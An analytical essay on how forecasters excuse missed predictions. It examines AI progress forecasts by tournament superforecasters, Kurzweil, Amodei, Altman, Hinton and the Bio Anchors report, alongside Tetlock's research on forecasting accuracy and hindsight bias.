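In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), specialists and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds for four months and failed. A set of related forecasts from the tournament has since turned out wrong. Hadshar (2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

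By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
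| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the outcomes completely shared a cause, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 43, which is the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely outcome. The corresponding figures for the experts are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. Bad luck could explain part of both groups' misses, but the superforecasters would have needed more of it, because even on the more lenient calculation the results were nearly four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under theirs.

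Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts' smaller errors on AI don't show that they were better forecasters in general. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors there were larger. In 2024, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. On these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so some of their advantage on AI may have come from a general optimism about technology.

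The Forecasting Research Institute gives no reason in its summary for the errors about AI. Steinhardt suggested several in 2023, before the results were in. In their first forecasts for MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. They had not anticipated Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% around the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thought they might have run out of time, and that the experts might have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

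The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but apparently not by enough. In August 2023, the Metaculus forecast implied a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed a level that the superforecasters had given a 5% chance of being exceeded and the AI experts 30%. Metaculus had almost a year of extra information, which partly explains the gap. Steinhardt's explanation was that people without much practice in calibration don't realize how wide a 95% range has to be.

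One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew how well GPT-4 had done many months before the public did. So the result that others failed to predict partly existed already. The other forecasters can't be expected to have known a company's secret, but they could have allowed for the possibility that companies had better models than the public had seen.

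The tournament's forecasters also had a warning in the earlier miss on MATH by Steinhardt's first group, which one of them cited during the tournament as a reason not to underestimate progress again. According to Hadshar, teams listed faster-than-expected progress as an argument for earlier dates, and some people replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. That reply was reasonable in general, but the earlier miss was on the same test, which makes the later one harder to attribute to luck.

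These forecasters expected too little from AI, whereas Simon and Musk expected too much. Both groups can use the same excuse, that unlikely things sometimes happen. An optimist who uses it after an 80% forecast fails is claiming that a 20% chance came up, while a superforecaster who uses it after missing the Olympiad result is claiming that a 2.3% chance did.

Anyone who uses the excuse should also reconsider their remaining forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, but only five of them answered, so their figure could easily have been different. If a common cause, such as faster progress in general, explains the four misses, it should raise both numbers. Many of the forecasters have presumably changed their forecasts since 2022.

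The misses are much weaker evidence about whether AI will destroy humanity. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. A superforecaster can fairly say that being wrong about a mathematics contest does little to settle that dispute.

### The right mistake

Some of the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book said they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of caution. For example, an expert who wrongly predicted a war might say that failing to predict a real one would have been far worse.

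Tetlock tested this by changing the scoring so that forecasters lost less for the kind of mistake they considered less serious. In an invented example, a hedgehog gives each of ten possible wars a 90% chance, a fox gives each 40%, and three of the wars break out. On the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, the hedgehog gets 0.57 and the fox 0.22. If errors about wars that never happened count only a quarter as much, the scores are about 0.145 and 0.136, so the fox is still slightly ahead. The hedgehog takes the lead only if errors about wars that never happened count less than about 23% as much as errors about wars that did.

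In Tetlock's data, no reasonable adjustment closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. LeCompte's summary suggests this was because some hedgehogs exaggerated the chance of change for the worse and others the chance of change for the better, so forgiving false alarms about disasters would help only the pessimists. Tetlock also gave extra credit for bold predictions that came true, but this didn't make up for the hedgehogs' many bold failures. The Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk (2007) lists the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait among the hedgehogs' successes, and a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000 among their false predictions. Gardner and Tetlock accept that someone might think the rare successes are worth all the errors, but they call this a value judgment.

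Adjusted scoring also rewards people for exaggerating. If w is how much an error counts when the event doesn't happen, compared with when it does, then a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by stating:

stated probability = p / (p + (1 − p) × w)

If w is one quarter, a forecaster who thinks a war has a 30% chance should announce about 63%. People who hear the 63% can't tell how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects the forecaster's fear of failing to predict a war.

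Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence agencies to distinguish an analyst's forecasting skill from the analyst's threshold for raising an alarm. They describe two analysts who are equally good at telling stable governments from unstable ones. One raises the alarm on slight evidence and the other waits for strong evidence, so they make different mistakes. An agency that has just missed an attack can lower its threshold for warnings, but it will then get blamed for false alarms instead, without having become any better at forecasting.

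Warning too early is a better mistake than warning too late when the precaution costs much less than the harm it would prevent. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. An analyst who puts the chance at 15% should recommend it. The loss probably won't happen, but the advice will still have been right. In a passage of *Superforecasting* quoted by Bet On It, Tetlock and Gardner say that good poker players consider it a beginner's mistake to judge a decision only by its outcome.

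But the analyst has no reason to say 80% when 15% is enough. Another company might face the same $200 million loss but need a $60 million safeguard, which is worth buying only if the probability is above 30%. That company would waste its money if it relied on the exaggerated forecast. If the analyst gives the honest figure, both companies can compare it with their own costs. After repeated false alarms at 80%, they would also learn to ignore the next warning, which might be accurate.

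In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. It could defend the precaution without claiming that the danger was likely. The *AI 2027* forecasters can make the same argument if 2027 passes without the events in their scenario. They gave that year about a 20% chance when they published, which could be enough to justify preparing for it, but the argument would not excuse anyone who had told the public that 2027 was nearly certain.

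Which mistake is safer also depends on who is relying on the forecast. Underestimating the speed of AI progress, as the superforecasters did, is the greater risk for a government that has to write safety rules before powerful AI arrives. A medical student choosing a specialty in 2016 had more to lose from overestimating it, as Hinton did.

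## The claim that the prediction came true after all

In all the other defenses, the forecaster admits that the predicted event did not happen on time. The forecaster can instead claim that the prediction, read properly, came true.

Suppose the Oslo analyst had written only that "driverless taxis will be running in Oslo by the end of 2027", and the deadline passed without anyone selling such rides. She could still claim success by changing the event to include free trips for invited guests. She could change the population, meaning the people or places the forecast covers, by including a shuttle at Oslo's airport, which is well outside the city. Or she could lower the standard of proof by citing a company's announcement instead of a permit.

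This defense can support a theory more than any of the others. A complete excuse would leave the analyst's confidence in her theory at the original 80%, but counting the miss as a hit would raise it to about 91%.

### Remembering a better forecast

Some forecasters sincerely misremember their predictions as closer to what happened than they were. For his 2005 book, Tetlock had experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. He could then compare their memories with the recorded numbers. Collins reports that many experts claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and that foxes did this less than hedgehogs.

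In 1992 and 1993, Tetlock asked experts to recall the probability they had given in 1988 to the Soviet Communist Party losing its monopoly on power. On average, they remembered a number 31 percentage points too high, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. An expert who had said 20% and remembered 51% would think her Brier penalty was 0.24, about the same as for a 50% forecast, when it was really 0.64.

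Forecasters who claim that a missed prediction came true have sometimes convinced themselves that it did, according to Swedroe's summary of Tetlock's evidence in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*. People also misjudge what they would have predicted when they have no forecast to defend. In a 1975 experiment described in *Hindsight bias*, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The researchers told each of four groups that a different ending was the real one, and told a fifth group nothing. The students then said how likely they would have thought each of the four endings. Each of the four groups gave the ending it had heard a substantially higher probability than any other group did.

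One of Tetlock's hedgehogs suggested that this kind of forgetting is useful because it unclutters the mind. It may be, but an expert who remembers being nearly right has no reason to change anything. Tetlock could at least show his experts the numbers they had given, whereas a forecaster who used only words can reread the original sentence and still misremember what it meant.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

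The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that information technology improves at a steady exponential rate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The number of predictions depends on how one divides up the text, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives another count he made for the same book, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct out of 108.

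Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organized an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions. He divided them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forum Less Wrong and a futurology forum on Reddit (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work. They graded the statements in random order, marking each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade. Armstrong allowed two extra years, so the graders could count anything that had come true in the United States by 2011.

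| Graders | Number of judgments | Correct or mostly correct | Wrong or mostly wrong | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 531 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia's volunteers | 204 | 30% | 57% | 13% |

For Kurzweil, the last column holds the predictions he called partly correct. For the volunteers, it holds the ones they couldn't decide.

Kurzweil's main reason for the "essentially correct" verdicts was that he had predicted by decade, so a technology that was a year or two away should count. For example, he had expected a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM planned to start one up in 2012. This is the timing defense, except that he counted the late technologies as successes. But counting them explains little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. If none of these 12 predictions counted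 as correct, his score would still be 78%, and the volunteers had already allowed two extra years.

Most of his longer defenses depend instead on how the prediction's words are interpreted. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people wore iPods on their sleeves and because, he argued, "personal computers" should include any computer that serves an individual. He also cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, though a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket in any ordinary sense.

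He also marked as correct his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, counting music players and cameras as computers. He has a better case here, because the original passage described devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, which sounds a lot like a smartphone. But few cameras in 2009 did any of those things, which weakens his case for counting them.

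Another prediction was that people would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil counted nearly a dozen by including the printer on the desk and pointing out that some devices contained more than one processor. One reader of Armstrong's results objected that a chip with several processing cores did not count as several computers in 1990 either.

Sometimes the wording favors Kurzweil. He had said there would be displays that project images directly onto the eye, and by 2009 a few existed, mostly for military use. A critic who called the prediction false because hardly anybody owned one was adding a condition that Kurzweil had left out.

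The volunteers' grades have problems too. Armstrong told them to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, which is sensible but bound to lower a vague writer's score. Volunteers may also not have known how far some technologies had spread, while Kurzweil may have overestimated this. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested showing graders Kurzweil's evidence to see how many would change their minds, which would help separate disputes about facts from disputes about wording.

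Splitting passages into separate predictions also affected the score. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the passage scored 50% even though its only interesting prediction was wrong.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought a score of even 30% was much better than chance for such specific predictions, though he admitted this was only his impression. His criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is better supported, since two groups using slightly different methods both gave Kurzweil less than half the score he gave himself.

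### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more precise forecast in March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code," "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

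Amodei gave a figure of 90% and a deadline of about September 2025, but "the code" could mean everyone's code or Anthropic's. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which might refer to his own company. However, he was answering a question about AI's effect on employment in general, and Fortune (2025) reported that week that he meant 90% of all the code produced.

On that reading, he missed by a wide margin. In September 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code in finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for exact figures, but the forecast would have failed even if the true shares had been twice as high.

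Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the forecast, quotes Amodei's later statements about it. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In a later interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and said it was not uniform.

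His complaint about the engineers is fair, because he had said from the start that they would still have work to do. The rest of his defense is weaker, because it narrows the forecast to Anthropic and some of its customers, and then to only some teams.

The prediction probably failed even for Anthropic. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If one also counted scripts run once and thrown away, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

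Redwood took Amodei to have given his forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. Redwood had expected it to fail and guessed that its own view would have won "a little over 1 bit" of credit, meaning the outcome was slightly more than twice as likely under that view as under Amodei's. A reader who had been undecided between the two should have lowered their confidence in Amodei's view from 0.50 to about 0.33. Amodei could have accepted this modest loss and said that he was early.

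Later figures would have supported him. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more careful figure in June, putting Claude's share of merged code in May at over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. It explained that the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code when they estimated 90% or more.

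Anthropic then stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic has an incentive to impress investors, but a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than a remark in an interview. By this measure, the forecast came true at Anthropic about a year after the end of Amodei's range.

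For software in general, the answer in late 2026 depends on how one counts. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Google's share, 75% in that report, was 25% in October 2024, according to TechSpot. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a similar result from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

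But an average over developers can be well below AI's share of all code, because developers who use AI heavily also produce much more code. According to Anthropic's June article, GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026. If people made a billion commits by hand in 2026 and AI made the rest, AI's share would be about 93%. This is only a rough indication because commits vary greatly in size, but Amodei's forecast, though wrong for September 2025, may have come true for everyone's code during 2026.

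### Agents that join the workforce

In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on his blog that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. That June, in the essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that agents that can do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025. He wrote this before his deadline, and the claim was slightly different, since agents can be capable of such work without having changed any company's output.

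*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) scores Altman's forecast as missed. It lists the forecast as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", leaving out "may" and "first". With those words included, even a few agents could be enough to fulfill the forecast. Anthropic's engineers began merging more code per day in 2025, after Claude became able to run code itself, so agents had arguably changed at least one company's output. But many people took Altman to mean that agents would become ordinary colleagues across the economy that year, which did not happen.

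Altman can reasonably claim that his prediction was correct as worded, but he deserves little credit for it. Suppose a believer in rapid progress would have given such a weak statement a 99% chance of coming true, and a skeptic 90%. When it comes true, a reader undecided between them should raise their confidence in the believer's view only from 50% to about 52%.

### When rereading is fair

A forecaster can fairly ask people to reinterpret a prediction if the original text supports the new reading, an outsider would have read it that way before the outcome was known, and the forecaster reads other people's predictions just as generously.

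Critics also have to stick to the original wording. Redwood points out that people often quote Amodei as saying that AI would write essentially all code within a year, when he said that it "may". Dropping that word changes the forecast after the fact, in the critic's favor.

The best evidence of how outsiders would have understood a forecast is how they interpreted it before the deadline. Fortune's article is useful because its reporter did not know whether Amodei would turn out to be right. If Amodei thought the reporter had misunderstood him, he could have said so in March, when he had nothing to lose by correcting the article.

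When no early reports exist, graders can test how loose the wording is. Half of them judge whether "computers are common in jewelry" is true, and the other half judge "computers are not common in jewelry". If 60% of the first group and 65% of the second call their statement true, the percentages add up to more than 100%, so at least some graders would have accepted whichever statement they were given. A forecaster deserves little credit for a prediction worded that loosely.

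Kurzweil's best-known bet is a good test of equal latitude. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 over whether by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it has to convince judges that it is human. Kurzweil accepts that if a computer failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money. But he says his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because skeptics like Kapor believe he is off by centuries.

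If they do believe that, a pass in 2033 would be strong evidence for Kurzweil's theory over theirs. But Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029. If one passes in 2028, a skeptic who had expected it in the early 2030s could also claim to have been essentially correct, and Kurzweil would have to agree.

### How far written criteria help

Kurzweil admits that he would lose in his own example because the two men wrote detailed rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, and the computer has to fool at least two judges. Kurzweil therefore doesn't win the bet if a chatbot passes for human only in a short conversation.

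Rules like these work well as long as the world stays roughly as the people who wrote them imagined it. For the Metaculus forecast of the first "weakly general AI system", a single system has to meet several conditions, including passing a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, and learning to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within a limited playing time. An AI could do most office work and still not count because nobody had trained it on the game. People would then get a clear answer to the question but learn little about what they had wanted to know.

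Ordinary words can also cause disputes over a carefully written rule. In 2025 traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organizations called a suit. Hardly anyone disagreed about what he had worn, but there was a long dispute over whether it counted as a suit before the market settled on "No".

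A criterion for Amodei's forecast might have required Claude to write 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic in September 2025, as measured by the company's records. Redwood asked for roughly this kind of precision, preferably in an official document. But Anthropic says that the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that ordinary software generates. If such lines made up 12% of the total, Claude could write everything that a person would otherwise have written and still reach only 88%. The criterion would also have to specify whether such lines count.

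The verdict on a forecast also depends on who writes the rule for judging it. AI Forecast Ledger counts Hinton's forecast about radiologists as correct only if their numbers or the demand for them had fallen by about 2021. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists makes that a natural test, but in the words the site quotes, he predicted that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", which could be true while hospitals kept hiring. The site reports that two AI models checked the verdict blind and agreed with it, but that doesn't show whether headcount was the right measure, which only Hinton could have settled in 2016.

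## How often AI forecasters use each defense

No published study appears to have measured how often AI forecasters use each of these defenses. Someone would have to choose a set of forecasts, wait for their dates to pass and record how every forecaster responded. AI forecasters have also had few results to respond to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the methods for forecasting AGI immature, partly because they lack resolved predictions to calibrate against.

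### What the existing collections record

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed 257 public predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five predicted when AI would match human thinking, and Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Fifteen of those years had already passed. A study of defenses could start with those 15 predictions, but the database records only the predictions and the kind of argument behind them, not what the forecasters said afterward.

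One reason so few AI dates have come due may be that 34 of the 95 predictions in the database put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common suspicion that forecasters like this distance because it is near enough to make their work sound relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The numbers fit that suspicion, though forecasters who honestly have little idea when AI will arrive might pick the same distance.

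One of Armstrong and Sotala's main results, that experts' predicted dates looked just like other people's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had read a spreadsheet column as marking experts when it marked predictions that relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. Sorting replies into defenses requires finer judgments than this, so anyone who does it should publish the data for others to check.

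A later version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 entries, after its editors removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions that the same person repeated within ten years. Its forecasters are not very varied. Muehlhauser (2016) found that 46 of the 65 entries came from early AI scientists, members of a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

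Surveys avoid some of this by asking everybody the same questions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022 that covered the same 32 milestones. The typical predicted date was about three years later in the second survey. This is weak evidence of the timing defense, because only 45 of the 740 researchers in the second survey had taken part in the first, so most of the 2022 predictions came from people who had no earlier answer to defend.

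Two newer lists record outcomes but not how forecasters explained their misses. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted four as missed, one each by Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Altman. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people.

### Seven forecasts and their defenses

A small count is possible for the AI forecasts already described, using these rules:

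- The forecast gave a date, the date passed without the event as most people had understood it, and the forecaster commented afterward.
- Predictions that someone made together and later defended together share a row.
- A new date for the same event counts as the timing defense, even if the forecaster doesn't mention the old one.
- A narrower reading of the forecast counts as rereading, even if the forecaster doesn't claim that the narrower version came true.
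- A concession requires both an admission of error and a change in the reasoning.

A row can have several marks, which record what the forecaster said, whether or not it was justified. The year in brackets is the year of the later comment.

| Forecast | Timing | Close call | Shock or failed condition | Self-negating | One miss proves little | Rereading | Concession | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
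| Simon and Newell, four milestones by 1967 (1994) | x | | x | | | x | | |
| Minsky, AI "substantially solved" by the 1990s (2001, 2003) | | | x | | | | | |
| Kurzweil, predictions for 2009 (2010) | x | | | | | x | | |
| Musk, coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017 (2018) | x | x | | | | | | |
| Hinton, radiology by 2021 (2025) | x | | | | | x | | |
| Musk, AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (2026) | x | | | | | | | |
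| Amodei, 90% of code by September 2025 (2025) | | | | | | x | | |
| **Count** | **5** | **1** | **2** | **0** | **0** | **4** | **0** | **0** |
| *AI 2027*, interim markers for 2025 only (2026) | interim | | | | | | interim | |

The count excludes *AI 2027* because its main dates haven't passed. The AI Futures Project used the timing defense for the forecast's 2025 markers when it measured the delay and moved its dates. Its response is also classified as a concession because it had changed the model behind those dates.

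Timing and rereading are the most common defenses in the table, as one would expect when milestones can still happen and forecasters defined them loosely. The table has no cases of the self-negating prediction defense, which is also unsurprising. All seven forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, and people rarely try to prevent AI from gaining abilities such as playing chess well.

The count of zero concessions depends heavily on how a concession is defined. Simon, Kurzweil and Hinton all admitted that something they had predicted was wrong or late, so a coder who accepted any admission would count at least three. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* presented Hinton's reply as an admission of error, while Fortune described it as a clarification that he had meant only image analysis. A coder who read only one of these articles might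 mark the reply as a concession or as rereading, depending on which one it was.

Under the stricter rule, Hinton would have had to explain what was wrong with the reasoning that led him to call his five-year forecast "just completely obvious", as quoted in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Instead, he kept the direction of the forecast and gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic.

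In a few minutes of Stewart's interview *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), Simon used three defenses of his 1957 prediction about chess. He said he had been off "by a factor of four". His "alibi" was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. He also claimed that the other three predictions from the same talk had come true within ten years: that a computer would prove an important theorem, that one would compose good music, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

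Simon's claim about music was easier to make because he remembered a weaker forecast than the one he had made. The original, which Muehlhauser quotes, was for music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". By 1994 Simon remembered it as music "of aesthetic interest", and his evidence was that several professional musicians had liked some computer pieces he played for them without saying what they were.

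His new date for chess was better. He said it would take 40 years instead of ten, which meant 1997, the year Deep Blue won. Chess programs were already very strong by 1994, so this forecast was much easier than his 1957 one, but it could still have failed.

Even then, Simon called his 1957 predictions highly successful and said he would make them again for the same reasons, in a 1998 email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). According to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, he was pleased that Deep Blue won but disappointed that it used brute force instead of heuristics. He seems to have noticed that part of his reasoning had failed, which makes his defense in the email harder to justify.

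The table omits several well-known forecasts. Altman's comment that agents had arrived came before his deadline. Goertzel's forecast of a singularity within ten years has no later comment from him. Musk's 2026 dates were for a weaker claim than his 2020 forecast of "vastly smarter" AI, so they don't clearly renew it. Including the Altman and Musk forecasts would bring the table to nine rows, with six marks for timing and five for rereading.

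### Why the counts can't be turned into rates

The table contains seven forecasts that people remember, two of them by Musk. Longer lists are also skewed toward a few people. In Keenable's list of 44 missed predictions, nine people account for 23, and Musk alone for six. The list also includes only predictions that somebody later assessed, which favors bold claims by famous people. An obscure researcher who missed a predicted date in 2015 was probably never asked about it.

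Famous people can also be credited with forecasts they never made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that AI would match an ordinary person within three to eight years. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied saying so at the time and later called the quotation made up. His denial is believable because the article contains errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. The six defenses are ways of explaining a missed forecast, so none of them covers Minsky's denial that he made this one.

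The rules for the table require a later comment, which excludes forecasters who say nothing, so the zero for silence doesn't measure how common silence is. Dropping this rule wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who seems silent may have replied in a podcast or a private talk, and failing to find a reply is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

People who volunteer a comment may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts found that people who publicly offered dates for human-level AI gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people did in surveys. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who speak up have more striking things to say. Likewise, people who publicly defend a missed prediction may have better excuses, or enjoy arguing more, than those who stay silent.

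The counts can't be compared with Tetlock's ratings from 1998 because his specialists rated ready-made statements, whereas the AI forecasters chose what to mention. None of the AI forecasters in the table said that their subject was too unpredictable for one miss to matter, but some might have agreed if asked.

The forecasters also defended themselves at different times relative to their deadlines. Amodei did so within weeks of his, while Simon spoke 27 years after his, when chess programs had improved enough to make the timing defense look plausible. If someone had interviewed Simon in 1968, soon after his deadline, he might have answered differently.

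### Forecasters who published a reckoning

Some forecasters check their own forecasts without being asked. Todd found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little from AI, and he included himself in the comparison. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. By his account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

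Todd identified two errors in his reasoning. The first was that he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. The second was that he misjudged how test scores rise. If progress is steadily exponential, a jump from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors. This is a full concession, though he may have been too hard on himself about the first error, since a forecast between two trends is reasonable when one can't tell which will continue.

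Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. About half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so one might have expected their forecasts to be too optimistic.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
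| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were too low on three of these questions, too high on two and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Among the results that were easy to check, their largest absolute error was on revenue, and Epoch AI tested two excuses for it. One was that some forecasters might have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the yearly total.

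The survey had also given them an outdated starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many had expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is $3.2 billion above the median forecast. That forecast missed by $14.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error.

The most detailed account of a single mistake is Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. It examines Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that put AGI around the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the available computing would grow. Alexander argues that most of this analysis held up and that one number caused most of the error.

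That number was algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing a given result needs each year because of better methods. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but it was closer to 200%. This error and smaller ones led Cotra to expect effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. At the actual rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 12 years instead of about 22.

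Cotra relied mainly on a paper about how much less computing power it took to match a 2012 image-recognition program than it once had. Researchers later found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like this. She also lowered the paper's estimate because she thought researchers find it easier to improve on narrow tests than on general abilities. She said that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

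Alexander uses a belief-system defense, because he keeps the theory that growth in computing drives AI and blames a side assumption. The defense is well supported, since later measurements show which assumption was wrong and by how much. Another analyst put the measured growth rates into an updated version of the model and got a date of 2030 for AGI, a new prediction that can fail. Alexander notes that this date matches what people now expect, but agreement with current opinion is a weak test of the prediction.

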